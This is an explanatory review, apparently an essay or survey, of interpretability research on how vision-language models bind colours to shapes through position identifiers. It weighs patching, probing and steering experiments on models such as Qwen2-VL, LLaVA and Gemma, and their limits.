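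In another experiment, they estimated the difference between the two identifiers and exchanged them, as Feng and Steinhardt had done. Accuracy for the two objects fell from 100% to 0% and 5% when they exchanged the objects' identifiers, and to 5% and 0% when they exchanged the items'. Exchanging both restored it to 100% and 95%, while random vectors had no effect. Exchanging the colour words' identifiers also had no effect. They had predicted this, since the object and the item still share a number. But the result would be the same if the colour words had no identifier, so the experiment doesn't establish that they have one.

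The solids always occupied the same two positions in the image, so a location code could produce all of these results. The researchers estimated the difference between the objects' identifiers by comparing the same green sphere as the first object in one image and as the second in another. The resulting vector may be only the difference between the two positions. The cone may likewise have acquired item P because it was now in the sphere's position.

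The researchers tested for position by swapping the two objects' token positions, and the answers stayed the same. But the swap changed only the positions that the language backbone assigns to the tokens, not the position information that the vision encoder had already put into them. Their edits also included a three-token margin around each five-by-five-token object, so up to 96 of the 121 edited tokens in each view of the image were background. A stronger test would estimate the vector from objects in one pair of places and apply it to objects elsewhere, or in a different arrangement. Without it, we can't tell whether the vector belongs to the object, its rank or its exact location.

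### One prompt through three stages

Assouel and colleagues propose that a vision-language model gives each object an index, called a position identifier, based on where the object lies in the scene, and that three kinds of attention head retrieve and use these indexes. In one of their examples, an image shows an orange triangle, with identifier 0, and a purple triangle, with identifier 1. Given the prompt "There is an orange triangle and a", the model should continue with "purple triangle".

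In Qwen2-VL, the first stage takes place mainly in layers 12 to 16 of the language backbone. At the words "orange triangle", identifier retrieval heads match the description to the image and fetch that object's identifier, 0. In layers 18 and 19, at the final "a", identifier selection heads use the retrieved identifiers to compute the identifier of the missing object, 1. In layers 20 to 27, feature retrieval heads use this identifier as a query to find the matching image tokens and copy their features. The model can then continue with "purple".

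Text-only models seem to follow a similar sequence. According to *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision-Language Models* (2026), earlier studies found that order information forms at the entity tokens in intermediate layers and later moves to the final token, where the model uses it to retrieve the answer.

Qwen2-VL's activations at the final token change from representing the missing object's position to representing its features. Assouel and colleagues plotted these activations along their two directions of greatest variation. In layer 19, the activations formed separate groups by the object's position, while its colours and shapes overlapped completely. By layer 27, they were grouped by colour and shape, and the positions overlapped.

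To identify the heads responsible, the researchers patched individual heads and averaged the causal mediation score s over 50 samples for each kind of head. A high score means patching shifted the answer as predicted.

| Heads | Layers in Qwen2-VL | Where the researchers patched | Change in the second image | Predicted answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identifier retrieval | 12–16 | "orange triangle" | The triangles trade places | Orange |
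| Identifier selection | 18–19 | Final "a" | The triangles trade places | Orange |
| Feature retrieval | 20–27 | Final "a" | The purple triangle is pink | Pink |

When the triangles trade places, the prompt and the correct answer, "purple", stay the same. A head whose output contains only the missing object's colour gives the same output in both runs, so patching it changes nothing. A selection head's output, however, changes from 1 to 0. When that output is patched into the run on the original image, where 0 identifies the orange triangle, the feature retrieval heads fetch the wrong colour. In the test for feature retrieval heads, the colour changes but the place stays the same, so patching a head that outputs only an identifier has no effect. Together, the tests separate heads that carry a place from heads that carry features.

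The evidence is weakest for the identifier retrieval stage. In Qwen2.5-VL-3B, the highest score for an identifier retrieval head was about 0.16, compared with roughly 1.2 for identifier selection and 3.5 for feature retrieval. Identifier retrieval may be spread over many heads, or the effect of a single head may weaken before it reaches the answer.

It is also uncertain whether the selection heads pick the one object that the prompt has not mentioned or move on to the next object in a fixed order. With two objects, both procedures give the same answer. In an earlier version of the paper, Assouel and colleagues recorded what these heads attend to while Qwen2-VL describes four objects in turn. The heads attended mainly to the description of the object immediately before, which is enough to follow a fixed order, whereas picking the unmentioned object requires information about all the others.

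### Steering in rendered scenes and photographs

The researchers also tried to steer the models into naming the colour of the wrong animal by using average identifiers. They tested this on 200 rendered scenes with two coloured animals against realistic backgrounds. At the best settings, the steering succeeded more than 79% of the time for each of the three kinds of head in all seven models: Qwen2-VL, three sizes of Qwen2.5-VL, two sizes of LLaVA-1.5, and LLaVA-OneVision. For the feature retrieval heads, they changed the queries instead of the output, because they hypothesized that these heads use the identifier to search the image.

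Identifiers from the description task also worked in a task where the model had to name the colour of the object directly above, below, left or right of another. In the five models that had room for improvement, accuracy rose when the researchers added the identifier for the correct object's position. This suggests that the later heads read the same identifiers in both tasks. It does not mean that the models became better at spatial reasoning, because the added vector already indicated where the answer was.

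In ordinary photographs, nobody knows in advance which object should have which identifier, so the researchers let each model list the objects in a photograph and treated the list's order as the order of the identifiers. They averaged the selection heads' output just before the model named its first object, then inserted this average into the model just before it named the second object in other photographs. As predicted, the models often named the first object again.

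The first object can be almost anywhere in a photograph, so averaging across photographs should weaken any link between the vector and an exact location. But the average is taken at a point in the text where the model is about to fill in item 1 of a numbered list, so the vector could encode "first on the list" and have little to do with the scene. Letting the model list the objects in one order and then asking about them in another would help to distinguish list position from information about the scene.

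### Relative or absolute position

To separate absolute position from order, Assouel and colleagues kept one object in the centre of a three-by-three grid and arranged its three neighbours so that the four objects formed a two-by-two block in each corner of the grid in turn. An absolute code for the central object should stay the same in all four layouts, but a relative code should change.

In Qwen2-VL, the activations for the central object clustered mainly by layout, as expected if the model encodes relative position. The researchers also measured how similar the activations were across trials and compared the results with each hypothesis's predictions. The relative-position hypothesis fit better in all the Qwen models and in Idefics2, a model from another family. Its advantage was smaller in LLaVA-1.5.

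The two predictions overlap considerably. Along each axis, an object's absolute coordinate (0, 1 or 2) is the position of the block (0 or 1) plus the object's relative coordinate within the block (0 or 1). If all combinations are equally common, absolute and relative coordinates have a correlation of 0.71. A purely relative code would therefore resemble an absolute one to some degree, so a weak preference, as in LLaVA, is hard to interpret.

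A patching experiment distinguishes absolute from relative identifiers more clearly. The prompt for the first image mentions three of the four objects and omits the one in the centre of the grid, which is also the lower right member of its block. The researchers copied the output of the selection heads from this run into a run on a second image with a different layout, where the prompt omits two objects. One of these is in the centre of the grid, and the other is the lower right member of its block. If the model names the central object, the copied identifier is absolute, and if it names the lower right one, the identifier is relative. As with the similarities, the Qwen models showed a clear preference for relative position, and the difference was less pronounced in LLaVA.

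Assouel and colleagues suggest that LLaVA's position embeddings or its much smaller training set could explain the difference. *Grounding Isn't Knowing* (2026) reports that LLaVA-1.5's vision encoder uses learned absolute position vectors, which form distinct rows and columns when plotted in two dimensions. Qwen2.5-VL's encoder uses rotary encoding, which relies on offsets between patches. This may favour a relative code, but these offsets do not by themselves give an object's rank among other objects. The models differ in too many other ways for this comparison to establish the cause.

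"Relative" could mean several things here. In an evenly spaced block of four, the lower right object is second in its row and column, last in reading order, and below and to the right of the block's centre. A code for any of these would pass the test. Testing with unevenly spaced objects would show whether the models represent a rank or a distance from the centre of the group.

### Whether the identifier belongs to the object

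In the Qwen models, the position identifier behaves like a code for an object's relative order, not for the object itself. When two objects swap places, they also swap identifiers, and the object in the centre of the grid has a different identifier when its neighbours are in different positions.

The identifier still performs some functions of an object code. Unlike a category code, it can distinguish two identical cars because one is to the left of the other. It also links an object's shape to its colour without a separate representation of the object as an individual.

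The model could assign identifiers by layout and then keep each one attached to its object as the object moves, much as Pylyshyn's visual indexes do. It could also recompute them from the layout of every new frame. The results that Assouel and colleagues observed with still images are consistent with both possibilities.

### How much comes from the built-in position code

Assouel and colleagues argue that a position identifier is more than a copy of the position signal that every patch has from the start. The model must combine the different positions of an object's patches into one identifier for the whole object. The three kinds of head must also learn how to use this identifier, since the architecture does not prescribe their roles. The researchers also successfully swapped identifiers in the keys of the image tokens before the language backbone applied its rotary encoding, so the effect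 did not depend on that encoding.

This last point excludes only one source of position information. The vision encoder has its own position code, and *Linear Mechanisms for Spatiotemporal Reasoning in Vision Language Models* (2026) argues that identifiers of this kind arise in any vision-language model that uses positional encoding. The argument assumes that each patch's vector is approximately the sum of a content part and a position part, and that the word for an object attends mainly to the patch showing that object. Attention then adds a transformed copy of the patch's vector, including its position part, to the word's vector. Averaging over different contents leaves a fixed linear function of the patch's row and column.

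The argument makes it less surprising that information about position reaches the words. But the resulting code depends only on the row and column of one patch, so it represents absolute location. It doesn't explain why the identifier in the Qwen models changes when the object stays in place but its neighbours are in different positions. The preference for relative position is therefore the best evidence that these models process the built-in code further.

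Cui, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Vision-Language Models Get Left and Right?*, measured how strongly answers depend on the encoder's position code. They left the pixels in place but reversed the column numbers of the patches in the encoder, so that a patch on the far left had the position of one on the far right. Qwen2.5-VL-7B, Qwen3-VL-4B and InternVL3-2B then answered questions about left and right as they would for a mirrored image in 84.3% to 93.2% of cases. When the researchers instead reversed the column positions in the language backbone, at most 2.8% of answers changed on questions that a model had answered correctly for both the original and the mirrored image.

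These results suggest why Saravanan and colleagues' position test could miss a location code. They swapped positions in the language backbone, where position seems to have little influence on such answers, and left the encoder's information intact. The comparison is indirect because they used a different model and a question that did not mention left or right.

Cui and colleagues also shuffled the column numbers at random. The answer changed 19 to 31 percentage points more often when a shuffle reversed the order of the two objects than when it preserved it. The answer therefore tends to follow the order of the objects in the encoder's code. However, many answers also changed when the order stayed the same, so part of the effect is general disruption. The experiment measured answers, not identifiers, but its results are consistent with the model deriving relative order from the encoder's coordinates.

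### What makes identifiers emerge in training

Assouel and colleagues leave open whether the mechanism depends on the architecture, such as the separation of queries, keys and values, or on the training data. Li and Webb (2026) examined a related question in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, using small networks trained from scratch. The networks received a sequence of arbitrary tokens in the pattern ABA or ABB and had to complete a second sequence with the same pattern. For example, after "dog cat cat", "sun moon" should continue with "moon".

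The researchers estimated an average vector for each of the roles A and B, swapped the two inside the network, and counted how often the answer switched to the other pattern. This flip rate was near 0% after training on 200 different examples and reached 100% with 100,000. It also rose from 5% to 95% when a network with a small vocabulary learned ten patterns instead of two. Architecture mattered much less. A transformer that used the same matrix for queries, keys and values still reached 100%, and simple networks without attention developed the same signs of a symbolic mechanism. In a second task that paired entities with attributes, diverse data again led to binding identifiers.

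A network can answer accurately without such a mechanism. When every token always played the same role in training, accuracy on similar sequences stayed near perfect, but the flip rate fell from 98% to almost zero because the networks had learned which token goes with which role. A vision-language model could take a similar shortcut if its training images nearly always showed yellow bananas and red fire engines, since it could name the colour without locating the object. LLaVA's smaller training set is therefore a plausible reason for its less clear results. But Li and Webb trained only on sequences of tokens, so it is still untested whether diverse images produce position identifiers in the same way.

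### How visual training changes binding in text

Training on images also seems to affect how a language model links words. In *Seeing to Generalize*, Buzeta, del Rio and colleagues (2026) trained a 12-layer transformer on texts that list coloured shapes, such as a red circle and a green triangle, and then assign an item to each shape. The question gives only a colour, so the model must link "red" to "circle" and "circle" to its item. It learned this perfectly for up to eight shapes, but averaged only 37.2% on longer lists.

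The researchers continued training the same model with pictures of the shapes in place of the first list, and finally with a mixture of 20% pictures and 80% text. Each training example still contained no more than eight shapes. The model's accuracy on longer lists of text rose to 69.5%. Pictures take up many more tokens than short lists, so the improvement might have come from practice with longer inputs. To control for this, the researchers inserted meaningless tokens between the pairs.

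| Training | Accuracy on longer texts | Main way of binding in text |
|---|---|---|
| Text | 37.2% | Positional |
| Text with meaningless tokens | 57.5% | Positional, with some matching by content |
| Text, then pictures, then both | 69.5% | Matching by content |
| The same, with meaningless tokens | 83.6% | Matching by content |

The researchers used the patching method of Gur-Arieh and colleagues to determine how each model binds. The text-only model relied almost entirely on a pair's position in the list. After training with pictures, the model mostly matched words by content, and it continued to do so when its training included text again.

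Buzeta and colleagues attribute the change to shapes appearing anywhere in a picture, so that a shape's location gives no information about the answer. That can't be the full explanation, because an object's colour and shape share a location wherever the object is, and position identifiers use that shared location to bind them. The pictures may instead have removed a shortcut that exists only in text. In the published example, the shapes and the items come in the same order, so a model could go from the first colour to the first item without using the shape. A test with the two lists in different orders would show how much of the effect depends on this shortcut.

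The researchers found signs of the same shift in released models. On a two-step, text-only task, Qwen3-VL averaged 63.5%, compared with 48.2% for Qwen3, the corresponding language model. The advantage was smaller for Qwen2.5-VL (39.9% against 34.5%) and negligible for Qwen2-VL (30.8% against 30.6%). In each pair, the vision-language model had a higher ratio of reliance on content to reliance on position. The ratio rose from 1.82 to 2.46 in Qwen3, from 1.22 to 1.28 in Qwen2.5 and from 1.38 to 1.50 in Qwen2. It rose more in Qwen2 than in Qwen2.5, although Qwen2.5 gained more accuracy. Released models may also differ in their text training, so the small transformer is better evidence that pictures cause the change.

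These results are compatible with position identifiers because the two studies examined different kinds of position. Buzeta and colleagues measured whether a model uses the order of pairs in a text, while Assouel and colleagues studied the arrangement of objects in an image. A model may match words by content when it reads a list and still use an object's place in a scene to connect its colour with its shape.

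## Where in the model an object's position is stored

A vision-language model that uses an object's position in the scene to connect its colour with its shape must store that position until it answers. Three groups have looked for where it is stored by changing activations and measuring the effect on the answer. One found it at the image patches that show the object, another in strips that cross the whole image, and the third at the words that name the object.

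### Swapping identifiers in the keys of an object's patches

Assouel and colleagues showed models an image of coloured shapes and asked for the colour of one of them, such as the square. In their account, the feature retrieval heads use the square's position identifier as their query to search the image, so the identifier should also be in the keys of the square's patches.

To test this, the researchers averaged the keys of patches on objects with identifier 0, which gave d₀, and did the same for identifier 1, which gave d₁. They then exchanged the identifiers of two objects, A and B:

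K̃_A = K_A + α(d₁ − d₀)

K̃_B = K_B + α(d₀ − d₁)

Here K_A stands for the keys of all of A's patches at one layer. The researchers made the swap in every layer that contained one of the 20 highest-scoring feature retrieval heads. They did not change the values, from which the heads copy the colours. If A is a red square with identifier 0 and B is a blue circle with identifier 1, a query for identifier 0 matches the circle's patches after the swap. A model asked about the square should then answer "blue".

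Assouel and colleagues describe the swap as highly effective in all six models they tested: Qwen2-VL, three sizes of Qwen2.5-VL and two sizes of LLaVA-1.5. They conclude that the identifiers are stored locally, in the keys of each object's patches.

The experiment shows that changing these keys is enough to redirect the model. It does not rule out other copies of the identifier, because the researchers left the background unchanged. At an edit strength of α = 1, A's keys would move from d₀ to d₁, but the researchers set α to 2, which moves the keys twice as far in the same direction. An edit this large could outweigh conflicting information elsewhere, including the rotary encoding, which the model applies afterwards and which still reflects each patch's true position.

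### Strips of order information across the image

Cui, Prakash and colleagues, in *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision-Language Models*, first examined the tokens that enter the language backbone. Their synthetic images contain three items in a row or column: coloured squares, coloured shapes or pictures of objects. With the squares, the model might have to name the colour of the square to the left of the green one. The researchers trained a linear probe on the squares' tokens to classify each as left, middle or right, and it was almost perfect on new images.

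When the researchers applied the probe to the rest of the image, it also classified the background above and below the left square as "left". The predictions formed three strips, one for each square. The same pattern appeared with photographs as backgrounds. When the researchers placed the squares on a diagonal, the strips were diagonal too.

The strips could reflect each patch's own position, rather than order information that spread from the objects to the background. The left square was always in the same columns, so a probe can learn "left" as a range of columns and apply it to background patches there. In Gemma 3, whose encoder adds a learned position vector to every patch, the strips are present before the first attention layer. The probe gives the correct label a probability of 0.90 on background tokens in an object's columns and 0.20 elsewhere. These early strips can't depend on where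 the objects are, because no patch has yet received information from any other. In Qwen2-VL, which uses rotary encoding, the strips develop over the first five to ten layers of the encoder.

The encoder also computes some information about order. The researchers made two layouts in which the right-hand square of one was in the same place as the left-hand square of the other. A probe that used only location would have to guess whether a square in that place was the left or the right one, so its accuracy over all the squares would be at most 5/6, or 83%. In Gemma, a probe trained on both layouts reached 81% at the input and 99% by layer 10, so the later tokens must contain relative order. They also contain absolute position. A probe trained on one layout and tested on the other reached at most 10% in Gemma and 60% in Qwen2-VL.

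To test whether the backbone uses the strips, Cui, Prakash and colleagues made a second image with the two outer squares exchanged. If the original has red on the left and blue on the right, the second has the reverse. They copied the red square's tokens from the right of the second image to the left of the original, and the blue square's tokens from the left of the second image to the right of the original. Each place keeps its colour, but the tokens there now contain the order information of the opposite side. If the backbone uses the strips, a model asked for the square to the left of the middle one should answer "blue" instead of "red".

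Patching whole strips had this effect in Qwen2-VL-7B at the backbone's input and in its layers up to about layer 24 of 28. Patching only the squares' tokens did not reliably change the answer at any layer.

The two edits differ greatly in size. In Qwen2-VL, each square covers 2 by 2 tokens in a 12-by-12 grid, and each strip is 4 tokens wide. If the strips run the full height of the image, together they contain 96 of the 144 tokens, while the two squares contain 8. The experiment therefore shows that new order information on the squares is not enough when the rest of the image contradicts it. Patching the strips without the squares would test whether the background is enough by itself, which this experiment does not show.

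*Grounding Isn't Knowing* provides separate evidence that the surroundings matter. When researchers removed the tokens on an object, models became worse at locating it precisely, but their answers about spatial relations held up until the surrounding tokens were removed too. The surrounding tokens may therefore contain enough information to tell left from right, but not enough to give an exact location.

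Strip patching works at different layers in different models. In Qwen3-VL-8B, it has no effect at the input to the backbone but does have one from layer 1 onwards. This fits the model's design, which also adds features from other depths of the encoder to the backbone's first layers. In Pixtral-12B, strip patching works only in layers 8 to 17, which suggests that the backbone computes the order itself. Pixtral was much less accurate than the other models on the synthetic images, at 55 to 63%.

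### The backbone's backup

The researchers then removed the encoder's order information. They replaced each square's tokens with those of a square of the same colour that had appeared alone in the middle of an image, and took the background tokens from an empty image. Qwen2-VL-7B's accuracy fell from 100% to 60% on squares, 62% on other shapes and 43% on pictures of objects. Guessing would give 33%.

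After this alteration, patching only the squares' tokens did change the answer, in layers 11 to 20. The backbone had rebuilt the order on the squares' tokens, presumably from its own position encoding or from the sequence of the tokens. The rebuilt code is almost entirely relative. In the shifted layouts, patching it produced the answer predicted by relative order, whereas patching the encoder's strips gave substantial probability to both the relative and the absolute answer. This could help explain why Assouel and colleagues found mostly relative identifiers in the Qwen models.

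Cui and colleagues, a different team from Cui and Prakash's, found signs of a similar backup. When they removed the column positions from the encoders of three models, accuracy on left-right questions fell to between 48% and 50%, about chance. In two of the models, a few questions were still answered correctly for both the original and the mirrored image. Reversing the order and position numbers of the image tokens in the backbone changed about 30% of those answers. Such changes to the tokens had hardly any effect when the encoder was intact. The 30% figure is imprecise because it comes from only 44 questions in one model and 47 in the other.

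When researchers remove part of a model's processing, the model may rely on a backup that it does not normally use. Salazar, Frank and colleagues (2026) showed this for object naming in Qwen3-VL-4B in *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models*. Patching indicated that the final token normally reads the object's identity directly from the image tokens. But accuracy did not fall when the researchers blocked that token's attention to the image, because the model could use visual information that had already reached the question's tokens. The order information in layers 11 to 20 may likewise contribute little while the encoder is supplying its own. But Cui, Prakash and colleagues found stronger order signals in these layers for vertical arrangements, which they take as a sign that the backbone sometimes reinforces the encoder.

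### Amplifying order in photographs

To test their account on photographs from COCO, Cui, Prakash and colleagues asked models whether one object was to the left or right of another, or above or below it. They asked each question twice, with the options in both orders, and required both answers to be right. They then added the probe's directions to every image token:

eₜ ← eₜ + αᵢwᵢ,

where eₜ is the token, wᵢ is the probe's direction for position i, and αᵢ is a strength between 1 and 15.

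| Result | Gemma 3 4B | Qwen2-VL-2B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy before the change | 52.7% | 60.0% |
| Errors corrected, best strength for each question | 40.2% | 54.5% |
| Same, with random directions | 9.6% | 13.1% |
| Errors corrected, one strength for all questions | 26.8% | 42.6% |
| Same, with random directions | 7.7% | 13.1% |
| Correct answers spoiled at a strength of 6 | 18.5% | 6.4% |
| Accuracy on all questions at a strength of 6 | 53.6% | 70.9% |

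The 40% and 54% figures are upper limits, because the researchers chose the best strength for each question after seeing the results. When they chose one strength on some of the errors and tested it on the rest, it corrected 24% of the rest in Gemma and 35% in Qwen2-VL, compared with 11% and 17% for random directions. These rates combine the horizontal and vertical questions and are based on only 62 and 52 errors. The order directions have a specific effect, but the method is much less convincing as a repair in Gemma, where it made almost as many right answers wrong as it corrected.

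It is also unclear why the method works. As written, the formula adds the same vector to every token, so the difference between a token on the left and one on the right does not change. The improvement must come from how the backbone processes the shifted tokens. Directions from a horizontal probe also corrected 33% of Qwen2-VL's vertical errors, almost as many as directions from a vertical probe (35%). The researchers suggest that both axes share a code for "first" and "second". Alternatively, the added vector may make the backbone rely more on position in general.

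### Position vectors on object words

In *Linear Mechanisms for Spatiotemporal Reasoning in Vision Language Models*, Kang, Chen and colleagues looked for position in the text. They asked a model a question such as "Is the dog to the left or right of the cat?" about a photograph and about its mirror image. At a chosen layer, they copied some of the activations from the mirrored run into the original run. They did this with all the image tokens, all the text tokens, or only the words for the two objects. They measured the effect as

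shift = (P_original − P_patched) / (P_original − P_mirrored),

where each P is the probability that the model gives, in that run, to the correct answer for the original photograph. A shift of 0 means that patching changed nothing, and a shift of 1 means that the model answered as it did for the mirror image.

Patching the image tokens had a strong effect in early layers, but the effect weakened in deeper layers. Patching all the text tokens became more effective in later layers. Patching the object words alone had an effect only in a narrow band of middle layers. Information about an object's position therefore seems to move from the image tokens to the object words, and then to other parts of the text.

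As a control, the researchers changed the image's colours instead of mirroring it, and the resulting scores were mostly noise. This result is hard to interpret because recolouring an object should hardly affect whether the model answers "left" or "right". The score's denominator is then close to zero, so even tiny changes produce huge scores.

Another of their experiments connects these results to binding. In each of 100 pairs of images, two objects stayed in place but swapped colours, and the model had to match a colour to an object. Patching the colour words in the middle layers affected the answer much more than patching other words. The researchers suggest that the model stores a colour's location at the colour word, then matches it with the location stored at the object's word.

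To isolate the position information, Kang and colleagues placed rendered objects at each point of a four-by-four grid. Let φ(o; i, j) be the activation at the word for object o when the object is at point (i, j). They subtracted the object's average over the 16 points, then averaged over N objects:

φ̄(o) = (1/16) Σᵢⱼ φ(o; i, j)

Δ(i, j) = (1/N) Σₒ [φ(o; i, j) − φ̄(o)]

The subtraction removes what the word "dog" contributes regardless of where the dog is, and the second average reduces the remaining object-specific information. In the middle layers, the resulting vectors formed an approximate grid when the researchers projected them onto a horizontal and a vertical direction.

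The researchers then steered 11 models on photographs by adding the vector for one side at an object's word and subtracting the vector for the other. This reversed a median of about 64% of the answers, compared with 29.5% for random vectors of the same length. The vectors were five times as long as the word's own activation, which may explain why random ones reversed so many answers. The difference of about 35 percentage points is therefore a better measure of the effect of position, though it may somewhat overstate it because the researchers reported the three layers where steering worked best.

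Words other than object words also contain position. In four models, vectors taken from object words reversed 46 to 81% of answers when researchers added them at object words, and 15 to 48% when they added them at the words "left" and "right" in the question. *Knowing Isn't Always Saying* (2026) reports a sharper contrast in ten models. Patching a spatial direction at the object's word shifted the answers, but patching the perpendicular direction there, or the correct direction at another content word, had almost no effect.

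The vectors also help locate the source of errors. When LLaVA-1.5 and Llama 3.2 gave wrong answers, the vectors on the two object words were more likely to put the objects in the wrong order. On synthetic images, inserting the correct vectors in the first layer of LLaVA's backbone raised its accuracy by 13.4%, while Llama's accuracy rose by about 1% at best. The researchers tentatively trace LLaVA's errors to its vision encoder and Llama's to the transfer from image to text.

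### From position embeddings to words

Kang and colleagues give a formula for their argument that these vectors come from the model's position encoding. The patch token at point p is roughly x_p = s_p + Pψ(p), where s_p is the content, ψ(p) is the position embedding and the matrix P converts it to the token's format. A word that attends only to its object's patch receives W_out W_V x_p, where W_V and W_out are the head's value and output matrices. Subtracting the average over the grid removes the content:

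Δ(i, j) ≈ W_out W_V P (ψ(i, j) − ψ̄)

The matrices are fixed once training ends, so the vectors on the words are approximately a linear image of the position embedding.

A rank-3 linear map from the position encodings explains 85% of the variation in the vectors in LLaVA-1.5, 87% in Llama 3.2 and 90% in Qwen2.5-VL. A rank-2 map explains only 46 to 61%. The researchers suggest that the third dimension may be distance from the centre. The good fit is weak evidence for the derivation, because the researchers measured it on the same points they used to fit the map, and any two smooth functions of a small grid are likely to be related in this way.

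The derivation also assumes that the encoder's position information survives until it can reach the word representations. *Mechanisms of Object Localization in Vision-Language Models* (2026) casts some doubt on this. In LLaVA and InternVL3.5, linear classifiers could recover a patch's exact coordinates from early encoder layers but largely could not from the last. The coordinates became recoverable again in the backbone, most clearly at layer 12 in LLaVA-7B and layer 7 in InternVL3.5-8B. Coarse order may survive where exact coordinates do not, but some of the position information in these models' word representations could also come from the backbone.

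### Comparing the three interventions

| | Assouel and colleagues | Cui, Prakash and colleagues | Kang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| What they changed | Keys of object patches | Whole image tokens, on objects or strips | Activations at object words |
| Source of the change | Average difference between identifiers, doubled | Tokens from another image | Mirrored run, or average vectors at five times the word's length |
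| Where it worked | Layers with the top feature retrieval heads (mostly 20–27 in Qwen2-VL) | Backbone input up to about layer 24 in Qwen2-VL-7B | Middle layers |
| Models | Six Qwen and LLaVA models | Five Qwen, Gemma and Pixtral models | Eleven models from five families |
| Question | What colour is this shape? | What colour is the square to the left of this one? | Is this object to the left or right of that one? |

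Much of the disagreement over whether position is stored in the image tokens or the words probably comes from the different questions the models were asked. Once the words "dog" and "cat" contain the animals' positions, a model can compare those positions without returning to the image. To answer a question about colour, the model still has to get the colour from the image after working out which object to look for. This would explain why the image tokens stop mattering in the middle layers in Kang and colleagues' experiment but remain important until about layer 24 in Cui and Prakash's. Assouel and colleagues' three-stage account involves both the words and the image tokens, since identifiers first reach the words and later guide a search of the image tokens.

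Salazar and colleagues tested this kind of explanation in Qwen3-VL-4B. They gave the model one image but replaced its text tokens at every layer with those from a run on another image. Answers about the relation between two objects followed the replacement tokens for 98% of synthetic images and 91% of photographs. When the model had to name an object, its answers followed them for 0% of synthetic images and 3% of photographs. For the location of a single object, the figures were 0% and 90%. The model relied more on the text tokens to name objects when the prompt listed the possible answers.

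Salazar and colleagues use this result to reconcile the findings of Kang's group with those of Cui and Prakash's group, whose question they classify as recognition. This goes somewhat beyond their data, because their synthetic recognition images each contained a single shape, whereas finding the colour of the square to the left of another requires both a spatial relation and a colour. Other evidence supports the general point that the task matters. *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness* (2026) reports that when an image conflicts with a model's language prior, patching the text tokens changes only 0 to 2% of answers in nine models, while patching the image tokens reproduces most of the full effect.

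The type of question less easily explains the conflict over the object's own patches, because Assouel's group and Cui and Prakash's group both asked for a colour. Both also tested the 7B version of Qwen2-VL. The model computes a patch's keys from its token, so replacing a square's tokens at layer 20 also replaces its keys from that layer on. If those keys determined which colour the model retrieves, replacing only the square's tokens should have changed the answer, but the effect was weak.

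One possible reason is that Assouel and colleagues made a stronger change, doubling the difference between identifiers, while Cui, Prakash and colleagues used tokens with differences of natural size. Another is that Assouel and colleagues changed the keys directly in several layers, whereas a patched token passes through the later layers, where attention to the unchanged background could restore some of the old order. The relational question may also depend more on the background, because the model must find the middle square and then work out which square is next to it.

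To decide between these explanations, researchers could run all the interventions on Qwen2-VL-7B with the same images. They would ask the model for a shape's colour, its neighbour's colour, and the relation between the two. For each question, they would replace the object patches, the background of the strips and the object words separately, layer by layer, and repeat the key swap with α = 1 and α = 2. If the key swap succeeded at α = 1, the patches' keys would be enough for a direct question about colour. If it needed α = 2, other parts of the model would probably be contributing to the identifier. If patching the background alone changed the answer, the strips would do more than supply conflicting information. Varying the objects' positions would also ensure that "left" does not always mean the same columns.

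### What a feature's patch reveals about its object

A feature that is active on the patches of the left of two red cars may not be specific to that car. It may be equally active on the road below the car and the sky above it, like the probe in Cui and Prakash's experiment. Anyone attributing a feature to an object should therefore check the background in the same rows and columns, and see what happens to the feature when the object moves or disappears. A feature on a patch of sky can also influence an answer about the car.

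*Where To Look?* (2026) found a similar mismatch in CLIP. In 100 samples, a patch token's effect on how well the image matched a description was only weakly related to how much the patch overlapped the described object. Several influential patches did not touch the object's box at all. These are better evidence of the mismatch than patches with low overlap scores, because a small patch can score low even when it is entirely inside the box. The score is the shared area divided by the total area covered by the patch and the box. One highly influential patch scored 0.049, about the same as a patch entirely inside a box 20 times its size (0.05).

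Where a model stores an object's position depends on the layer and the question as much as on the image patch. When a model is asked whether a car is to the left of a tree, its answer may depend on the image tokens in an early layer and on the word "car" in a middle layer. Once the position information has moved to the word, removing a position feature from the car's patches might not change the answer, even if the model used that feature earlier.

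## Mixed-up attributes and wrong counts

If a vision-language model uses the positions of objects to link their colours and shapes, it should make mistakes when it fails to distinguish those positions. It may give one object the colour of another, or count an object twice. Researchers documented both kinds of error before they found position identifiers, so we can check whether the errors follow the pattern the mechanism predicts.

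### When objects share features

In *Understanding the Limits of Vision Language Models*, Campbell, Rane and colleagues (2024) gave tasks from psychology to GPT-4V, GPT-4o, Gemini Ultra 1.5 and Claude Sonnet 3.5. In visual search, the models had to determine whether a target was present among 4 to 50 other objects. When the target was a green circle among red circles, all four models were right every time, however many circles there were. When it was a green L among red Ls and green Ts, accuracy was about 90% with five objects and fell substantially as the number grew.

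A list of features alone is enough for the easy version, because green appears in the picture only if the target does. In the hard version, the picture contains green things and Ls whether or not the target is present, so the model has to work out whether any one object is both green and an L. Treisman and Gelade found the same contrast in people's search times.

In a description task, the models listed the colour and shape of every object in scenes of 8 to 15 objects. The researchers measured the risk of confusion by counting feature triplets, sets of three objects where one pair shares a feature and another pair shares a different one. A green X, a green triangle and a yellow triangle form a triplet, and a model that combines their features wrongly may report a yellow X, an error much like people's illusory conjunctions. The models made the most errors in scenes with the most triplets,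 and errors also rose with the number of objects.

The error score was the number of edits needed to correct the description, so it counts omissions and repetitions as well as false combinations. Scenes with many triplets also contain many near-duplicates, which a model might skip or list twice. The rise in the score is therefore good evidence that shared features cause errors, but weaker evidence that those errors are always illusory conjunctions.

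In another test, the researchers showed GPT-4V three pairs of objects, either in one image or in three separate images. Its accuracy at naming all the features rose from 85% with one image to 100% with three. The model could evidently recognise the features, and made mistakes only when more objects shared an image.

The counting task used 1 to 20 objects. Accuracy was very high up to five objects and dropped sharply from six. People have a similar limit of about four to six when they judge a number at a glance, although they can count far more one at a time. The models did best when every object had its own colour and shape, and worst when all the objects were identical. Campbell and colleagues attribute both the counting and the description errors to interference between objects that share features.

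Swapping features can't explain errors with identical objects, because two red squares that swap colours are still two red squares. The model must have failed to separate the objects or to keep track of them. The term "binding problem" therefore covers both this failure and joining the wrong features here.

### Position identifiers when features overlap

Assouel and colleagues tested whether shared features disturb position identifiers, using the task in which a model names the one object that the prompt leaves out. In the low-variety images, four objects combined two colours with two shapes, so each object shared its colour with one other object and its shape with another. In the high-variety images, each of the four objects had its own colour and shape. A larger version had nine objects, with either three colours and three shapes or nine of each.

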